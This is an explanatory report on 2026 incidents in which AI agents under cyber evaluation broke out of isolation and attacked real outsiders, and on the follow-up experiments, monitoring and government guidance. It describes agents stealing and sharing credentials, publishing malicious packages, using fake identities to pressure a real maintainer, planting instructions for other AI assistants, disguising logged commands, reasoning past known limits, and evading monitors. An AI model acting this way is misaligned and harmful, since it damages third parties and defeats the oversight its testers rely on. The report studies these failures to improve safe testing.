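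OpenAI also argues that its commercial products are much safer than the test set-up. In preliminary experiments, models attacked infrastructure outside the exercise less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and scaffold of OpenAI's coding product. This large reduction helps less when agents share what they find. If it had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, those seven could still have passed stolen credentials to everyone else on the message board. On 10 July a single agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials there for others to use.

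### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic was also measuring hacking ability, using capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. It told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew that the machines were connected to the internet. The prompt also did not specify where the models were allowed to look for the flag.

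In the most damaging case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs and attacked the real company instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

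Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that everything around it was simulated.

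An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets after failing to reach the intended one, and broke into another company's application. It was the best-behaved of the models involved, but it stopped only after the break-in, once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this may be a sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that.

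Anthropic did not notice these intrusions at the time. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it halted its cyber evaluations and began to search its old transcripts. It identified all three cases on 24 July, contacted the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

Anthropic found the fourth case in August while preparing transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* recounts that the model tried to leave the exercise eight times, but a faulty set-up kept it from quitting. It then got into a third party's machine, changed settings and read one person's private information. No human intervened, and the run ended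 when the model reached its usage limit. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

These attacks required much less skill than the one on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic, the three cases it reported in July involved basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. Once the connection was open, such techniques were enough to cause harm. The January case predates Claude Mythos Preview, so the jump in ability that AISI measured in the spring can't explain it.

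In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' values. In September, it also faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for continuing to try to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened with the isolation it had intended. Both explanations can be true, since the attacks required the open connection and the models' reasoning let the attacks continue.

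### One contractor, several customers

Irregular built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's cases, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Its other customers also had incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites earlier coverage of three breaches at three AI labs with one vendor, and separately mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

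A contractor can test many models in the same kind of environment, which saves work and makes the results comparable. But if a scenario's fictional company has the same name as a real one, any customer's model may find the real company when the environment is connected to the internet.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose any test environment has a 5% chance of containing a serious network error. If three developers each build their own, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has the error is:

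1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If three companies use separate environments, each with an independent 5% chance of containing an error, the chance that all three have it is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. If they share one environment, there is a 5% chance that the error affects all of them. Sharing therefore makes it less likely that any company has the error, but much more likely that they all do. It also allows one repair to protect every customer, if the first to discover the error tells the others.

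Old runs are difficult to check because the customer has to find out which machines had a live connection at the time, as well as read the transcripts. Anthropic carried out its July review with Irregular and selected the runs in which it thought internet access was possible. It missed a set of transcripts that also had access, including the January case.

Anthropic has since said that outside partners must meet requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. This suggests that it previously lacked such requirements or did not enforce them. A customer needs network logs and old configurations to investigate a contractor's past tests, and it has to arrange access to them before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, it depends on the contractor's willingness to help and on whatever records the contractor has kept.

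### What the reports can prove

The Hugging Face case is unusually well established because two companies investigated separately and identified the same event. Hugging Face described the intrusion before it knew who was behind it, and OpenAI's agents turned out to hold the same credentials that Hugging Face had found were stolen. This case alone shows that agents in a cyber evaluation can break out of their isolation and harm an outsider.

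It is much harder to say how often this happens. Anthropic's July review appears to offer a rate, since it found three cases in 141,006 runs:

3 / 141,006 ≈ 0.002%, or about one in 47,000

One of the three cases consisted of four runs, so six runs led to a break-in. Counting runs instead of cases doubles the rate to about one in 23,500. The three cases were also not independent, because all of them came from one contractor's faulty environments. Even if they had been independent, three cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

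The denominator is a bigger problem, because Anthropic counted runs in which it believed the model could have obtained internet access, rather than runs in which the connection was open. The published rate therefore depends on both how the model behaved and how often configuration errors occurred. A tester who wants to know how dangerous an open connection is would need the rate among runs that had one. If only one in a hundred of the counted runs did, for example, that rate would be about one in 470.

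Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is a rate of about one in 120 million, some 2,600 times lower than the July rate. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a great many transcripts in which an attack was never likely, not because the models had become safer.

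The larger search makes it less likely that Anthropic missed many similar cases. However, Anthropic used one of its own models to look for misconduct by its models, and an earlier automated search had missed a case.

No comparable rate exists for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. That is 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 0.8% if there were 90,000. Neither percentage would predict the result of the next test well, because the agents recruited each other. If the first few had not found a way to communicate, the number of attackers might have been close to zero.

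The dates of disclosure are also a poor guide to when the problem began.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it became public | Had the victim noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | Two had not; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third |
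| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Not stated |

All the cases became public within the same eight weeks, although the first had happened in January. Much of the apparent surge came from people starting to look for incidents. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed its case, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to report. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sensibly concludes in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

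Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a victim's criminal complaint could oblige prosecutors to investigate an AI developer. Laws that require companies to report incidents only partly solve the problem because, as The Next Web points out, the duty begins when a company knows about an incident. A developer with poor monitoring may honestly have nothing to report. According to the same article, researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites that the company had not disclosed.

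Outside investigators can correct some of this, but OpenAI set the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. It limited the dates to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked for the narrower period. Either way, the investigation excluded the May warnings and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the company's safeguards and its response, which would reveal the most about its security. The account of what staff saw and decided in those weeks therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

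Wijk and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they marked. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not question the research model that had led the attack. Because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

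The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7% of those the investigators assessed, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out more successful tampering.

METR says a fuller inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four cases. METR's long report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, was separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents and covered the company's use of AI to speed up its research, according to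 The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

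## AISI's own incident and the experiments that followed

In AISI's evaluation between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. The most serious attempts failed, some other actions had limited effects, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, its evaluation gives a figure for how often agents act against outsiders when they have a working connection. Anthropic's review did not, because Anthropic counted runs that only might have had a connection.

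The 8% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500. Anthropic counted only break-ins, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI's task was also hard, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. But AISI's figure is more useful to a tester deciding whether to leave a connection open, because it comes from runs where the connection existed.

### What the agents did

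In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to put malicious code into a public open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent was looking for a way into the simulated network and, because of chance resemblances, treated the project as part of the exercise. Neither the project nor its developers had any connection with AISI. The agent invented identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

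The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and hid instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might follow them. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

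Some agents also worked together, although AISI was assessing them independently. One posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed these instructions. AISI's agents communicated on a public website, whereas OpenAI's had used a shared internal server. An open connection can therefore weaken the separation between agents as well as their separation from outsiders.

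Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Sol opened accounts with outside internet services and used them to expose attack tools to the public internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The Hacker News warns against reading these counts as rates, because AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

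Many of the 17 actions also came from one agent's long effort, so counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of its 35 (3%). If the runs had been independent and the conditions the same, a gap this large in Sol's favour would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But some agents used what earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and the evidence for a difference is weaker than that figure suggests.

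AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the remaining 44 runs, which were split among the other five models, an average of about nine each. A model with a 20% chance of taking an unsanctioned action in each run would still have a 13% chance of taking none in nine runs (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13), so these results don't show that any of the five is safe.

### How AISI noticed, and the causes it gives

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, and Axios covered it the same day in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By then AISI had scanned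 around 40,000 older transcripts, iTnews reports.

AISI responded quickly to the alert, but the alert came on the fourth day of the activity. It also depended on an agent using a conspicuous route. If the agent had approached the same people over an ordinary connection, general monitoring might have missed it.

AISI attributes the incident partly to the agents' persistence. They used deception while trying to solve the range, although nobody had told them to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it seem that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. The unsolvable tasks in OpenAI's evaluation and the impossible task that AISI had described on 21 July also support this view. The faulty prompt cannot explain all the rule-breaking, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions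 they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI also blames gaps in its own precautions. It used an open connection, had no live monitoring, and gave no instructions to limit internet use or avoid manipulating people.

AISI's most important admission is that it was slow to reassess the risk of the open connection as models improved. A decision that was reasonable when AISI made it could become unsafe without anyone changing a setting. AISI had some warning that models were improving, since Claude Mythos Preview had completed a whole simulated network attack in April.

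Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises AISI's report as thorough, but questions why AISI was running such a test without better live monitoring and internet controls four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had halted its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days before AISI's began. A slow review cycle can explain why AISI's precautions were out of date in June, but it is a weaker explanation for why AISI started the test after OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's halt.

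### Whether the agents took their targets to be fictional

The company and network in a cyber range are invented, so an agent has good reason to treat the people it encounters there as invented too. If the Mythos 5 agent simply mistook real people for invented ones, clearer information might be enough to prevent a repeat. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed and said it could not be certain when the agent had recognised that its actions were real.

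The agent's written reasoning supports both readings. Obsolete reports that the agent first ruled out one method because real-world harm was "completely off the table". It later concluded, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and continued the attack. iTnews reports that the agent thought GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably real but appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

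In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which describes experiments on how much this distinction affected the model's behaviour. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

The experiments use compaction. When an agent's transcript becomes too long, software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers summarised the July run at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. The original wording misleadingly described real people and parts of the environment as simulated, so they replaced it with neutral language. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real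 internet.

In some trials, a model continued the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the outside world. In other trials, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task with all 16 clarifications, it went on with the attack in all 25 trials. The researchers counted preparing an attack as going on with it, so not all of these attacks were completed.

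They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and Mythos 5 continued in only three of 25 trials. Sixteen clarifications about the facts had not stopped it. AISI had left out such an instruction in July, and including it might have prevented the attack, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for testers to rely on. With only 25 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Testers would also normally put the rule in the prompt, where its effect may differ.

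These trials can't establish what the agent took to be true in July, because it did not have the 16 clarifications then. But they make an honest misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, because Mythos 5 attacked under conditions in which it could correctly say, if asked, that the target was real.

Other models had the same inconsistency to a lesser extent. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack under conditions in which they said it would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never continued it. The wording of the question affects this result. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

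The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Models often argued that the maintainer was not real because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers use such assistants. Models also often argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

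All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the maintainer was real, so a model that answered correctly had sound evidence to cite and less need for bad arguments. A fairer test would include simulated targets, to see whether models also make mistakes in the other direction.

Two other findings are harder to explain as ordinary error. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability is not the reason. As it continued with the task, it also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help a model finish its work. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic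 trained the model.

### How often models did the same in simulations

A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results from this evaluation for eight models. In each of its 100 invented scenarios, an agent receives a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Another AI model, Opus 5, runs the simulation, and the tested models' cyber classifiers are turned off. The researchers recorded how far each agent went towards delivering harmful code to someone outside the challenge.

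| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
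| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because its stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked. The attack rate in this evaluation rose with each newer OpenAI model, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 reached a length limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might otherwise have attacked more often.

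Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 almost never attacked, so capability alone does not determine how often a model attacks. Testers can't predict from a hacking score alone whether a model will stay within bounds.

Astra's rate is also difficult to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24% for Sol and under 10% for every other model. Astra might have been more cautious on a real network, so 32% may overstate the danger. The attacks still went beyond its instructions, whether or not the victims were real.

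OpenAI reported that, in its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This is consistent with AISI's result, because a model can improve across many kinds of restriction and still do worse on one kind of attack during hard hacking tasks.

Testers can't dismiss an attack just because the model called its surroundings simulated, since models sometimes do this when the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal use. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has described it as a simulation.

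### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic's newer models may have had low rates because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising such tests.

Anthropic and AISI both published analyses of the incident on 23 October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, in replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether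 better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' behaviour. Until someone runs a test that these models don't recognise as a test, AISI's caution is the safer basis for planning.

It is also uncertain whether a monitor would have caught the July attack. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that, in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company found its offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. The two statements concern different incidents and perhaps different monitoring systems, so they don't necessarily conflict.

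There is some evidence that another AI model could have recognised the danger in July. Obsolete reports that a model assigned to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, but not to raise an alarm, at one point refused, apparently because the text described plans to deceive people and evade security checks.

### The outside review

AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and in October that it was sharing the transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers Anthropic's own four incidents, not this one.

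For now, the detailed accounts of the July attack come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model. The two organisations worked closely and shared findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be. AISI also used Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to classify the models' behaviour in its experiments. METR could check those classifications against the transcripts and examine how AISI came to approve the test's internet access.

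## What testers changed and what governments now ask of them

While METR reviews the July attack, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have already changed how they test. All three stopped part of their work in the summer of 2026 and later restarted it under tighter controls. Governments then published guidance recommending many of the same measures. The measures take time, require money or make tests less realistic, and if tests become too unrealistic, testers may no longer learn what an attacker could do with the model.

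### What stopped and what resumed

AISI stopped its July runs on the day of the alert, 28 July, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most evaluation activity could resume. AISI reports that, with support from the NCSC, it has made the three changes it had promised to make before restarting: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tasks and their environments. It calls this the first phase of continuing work, and "most" implies that some tests had not yet restarted.

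AISI continued some of its testing during the pause. It examined GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September, partly in simulations where the agent's commands had no effect on the outside world.

Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Dagens PS's *AI-modeller hackade företag*, a Swedish news report, says the company paused outside partners' cyber tests of unreleased models for longer than its internal tests. Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that Anthropic had resumed testing by 31 August, when it described its changes. It moved engineers to security work, and it also adjusted how it trains its models because it blamed the incidents partly on the models' behaviour.

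OpenAI stopped other work as well as its tests. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), right after the Hugging Face incident the company paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could restart. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release.

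On 18 August OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and many Astra tests and training runs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety research first. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It paused training again in September and resumed it offline in October. Training offline protects against misuse that more secure tests would not prevent, since the agents that misused Hugging Face credentials in May were in training.

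OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe. Unlike a capability threshold, a safety case requires the developer to justify a run before starting it, even if no test has shown a danger. But the strength of the argument depends on its evidence, and the developer writing the case is the one that wants to start the run.

Irregular's customers have changed what they ask of outside testers. Anthropic has asked partners to work without a network connection by default when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, according to Dagens PS. OpenAI has promised, as part of its review of outside testing, to set clearer rules on when partners must report incidents to it. These terms address the "misunderstanding" that Anthropic blamed for its incidents, because without them each side could assume the other had closed the connection.

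The news site CyberScoop dates the incident in Irregular's test of OpenAI models to 29 July, five days after Anthropic identified three break-ins that had occurred during tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic had searched for them with Irregular, so the contractor probably knew of a problem before it ran the OpenAI test. A rule requiring contractors to stop similar tests for all customers after one customer's incident might have prevented the later case, but it would also have delayed results that developers expect within two or three days.

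### What a test loses when it runs offline

The most direct response to what happened at AISI and Anthropic is to take tests offline, because an agent without an internet connection cannot reach a stranger's computer. But AISI had left the connection open to make its test realistic, and an offline score may understate what a model could do for a real attacker.

The Zero Energy range gives some idea of the size of that loss. Both Astra models solved it without internet access, building or repairing tools themselves. Isolation evidently does not prevent a very high score when the attack is on a self-contained network. AISI has not published results for the same range with a connection, so nobody outside AISI can tell whether internet access would have made the attacks faster or cheaper.

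The loss is probably larger for attacks that involve people or public information, such as deceiving an employee or studying a company before breaking in. Testers can simulate these attacks, but a model may notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's scenarios. Simulation fully protects outsiders but gives weaker evidence of how the model would behave towards them.

Testers can also use an allowlist, which lets the agent reach only approved addresses. A gateway can record all the traffic. The agent can still install ordinary software this way, but any approved service may contain a flaw, as OpenAI's package server did.

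OpenAI says it has designed its new controls so that breaking into one system does not by itself give access to the internet. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent access rights. If agents get through one barrier, a second gives staff time to find and repair the flaw in the first. OpenAI says the engineering has come at "great cost" and has delayed its research.

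Testers also have to make sure that a test described as offline has no internet access. Irregular's tests for Anthropic had access, although the prompt said they did not. A false statement about this is worse than none, because it makes real companies look like part of the simulation. Testers can easily catch the simplest version of the mistake by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run.

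### Monitoring agents as they run

AISI noticed its agents' July activity only on the fourth day. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI thinks active monitoring would have revealed the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI's new system is an example of live monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity.

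This reverses the default that failed in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the summer, it mainly monitored its internal use of advanced models and its largest training runs, which it considered the highest risk.

An hour from detection to pause would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. It might not have helped when Mythos 5 published its harmful package, which did its damage within about an hour. Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks a model's commands before they run and blocks those meant to leave the test environment. This is quicker than any human response, but a false alarm interrupts a legitimate run and may lower the model's score.

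False alarms matter most when real incidents are rare. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of the runs where an agent goes out of bounds and in 1% of the runs where it does not. If r is the share of runs in which agents go out of bounds, the share of alarms that are real is:

0.95r / (0.95r + 0.01(1 − r))

At the 8% rate in AISI's July evaluation, about 89% of alarms would be real. At one in 10,000, the upper limit Irregular gives for its own advanced simulations, only about 1% would be real. Staff would then receive roughly 100 false alarms in 10,000 runs and, at half an hour each, could spend 50 hours checking them to find one real case. They might then start to expect false alarms and dismiss the real one.

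The extra computing needed for monitoring is a smaller obstacle for most tests, but it is a serious expense for a large training run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the model it watches, though the figure varies a lot. At that rate, monitoring would add about $34 to the $168 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

### Searching for mistakes and redesigning tasks

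Testers are also using AI to look for configuration errors in their own defences, as AISI was already doing before its July incident. OpenAI is investing in automation that would have its models continuously attack its test boundaries. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that its safeguards could then improve along with the models.

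If OpenAI is right, a more capable model would not necessarily widen the gap between attack and defence, because defenders could use it too. But an agent needs only one serious gap to get in, so a defender has to find them all. A monitor may also be misled by the same bad reasoning as the agent, as Anthropic's offline monitor probably would have been in one of the company's incidents.

An automated search for errors would probably not have prevented AISI's July incident either, because it looks for differences between the system and what its owners intended, and AISI had left the internet connection open deliberately. Only a person with the authority to question that decision could have changed it.

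AISI's review of its tasks addresses another cause, which is that models tend to break rules when a task seems unsolvable. Testers can check that an ordinary task has a solution by having a person complete it. They could not do this for Zero Energy, which had no planted route. The ranges that best measure the newest models may therefore also be the most likely to lead them to break rules. Given that risk, AISI was sensible to run Zero Energy offline with separate monitoring.

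### How much outsiders have checked

Outside investigators have established more about the incidents than about the fixes. METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, and METR's planned reviews at Anthropic and AISI concern past incidents. Investigators may explain why an incident happened and recommend better barriers without testing whether the new ones work.

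Most of what is known about the rebuilt environments therefore comes from the organisations themselves. The NCSC's help makes AISI's changes somewhat more credible, although the NCSC took part in the work and both bodies belong to the British government. OpenAI says it has attacked its own research systems to test them. Published attempts by outside teams to break out of the rebuilt environments would be much stronger evidence, but there appear to be none.

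Some of the organisations have made outside checks easier. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript. OpenAI has published specific figures for alert times and computing costs, which an auditor can test. AISI and Anthropic could publish similar figures without revealing how to defeat their controls.

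### Ten practices from three US agencies

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The document refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop called it the federal government's most detailed cyber security guidance for sandboxes in model tests.

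The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's security measures, controls or policies (explicit or implicit). "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the main cause of a control incident.

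This definition fits the summer's cases well. It covers agents that exploit a human mistake, so Anthropic's break-ins can count even though the open connection was an error. It does not depend on whether the agent believed its target was real, which investigators have found very hard to establish. It also includes implicit limits, so AISI's failure to tell its agents to leave strangers alone would not excuse the agents' actions. People could still dispute what counts as "significant".

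The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example might be the model that kept trying to get into AISI's own evaluation systems when given an impossible task.

The ten practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding to it, recovering from it and reporting it. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes all ten. The table lists some of their main measures, each with a 2026 failure it might have prevented or limited and a likely cost.

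| Recommended measure | Failure in 2026 | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use infrastructure once and limit contact between agents | OpenAI's agents shared a login and left each other messages | Slower and more expensive set-up |
| Restrict network access to an allowlist | AISI left the internet connection open | Less realistic attacks |
| State the limits of the task clearly | AISI gave no instructions to limit internet use | Little, but models may ignore them |
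| Stop affected runs automatically and pause similar agents | OpenAI let a run continue after an alert | False alarms end valid runs |
| Keep logs that agents cannot alter | Some of OpenAI's agents disguised the commands they had run | Storage and possible conflicts with privacy rules |
| Have humans, and models from another family, check key facts | Anthropic used Claude to look for misconduct by Claude | Staff time and wider access to sensitive transcripts |
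| Notify every affected party | Anthropic had reached only two of three victims when it published | Possible legal claims |

Instructions are the easiest measure to apply. In AISI's later experiments, instructions stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks but not all, so testers still need the technical limits that the agencies recommend.

The agencies also suggest placing canaries in the environment. These are planted items that an agent would touch only if it had gone out of bounds, so contact with one is good evidence of a problem. This avoids some of the false alarms that come from judging whether an action looks suspicious. But a canary works only if the agent comes across it, and testers cannot plant canaries throughout the public internet.

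Before restarting after an incident, testers should rebuild from verified versions and confirm that their monitors and shutdown controls work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A replay can confirm only that staff have closed a known hole. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through a different one the next day. So it is at least as important to follow the agencies' advice and expect agents to find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities frequently.

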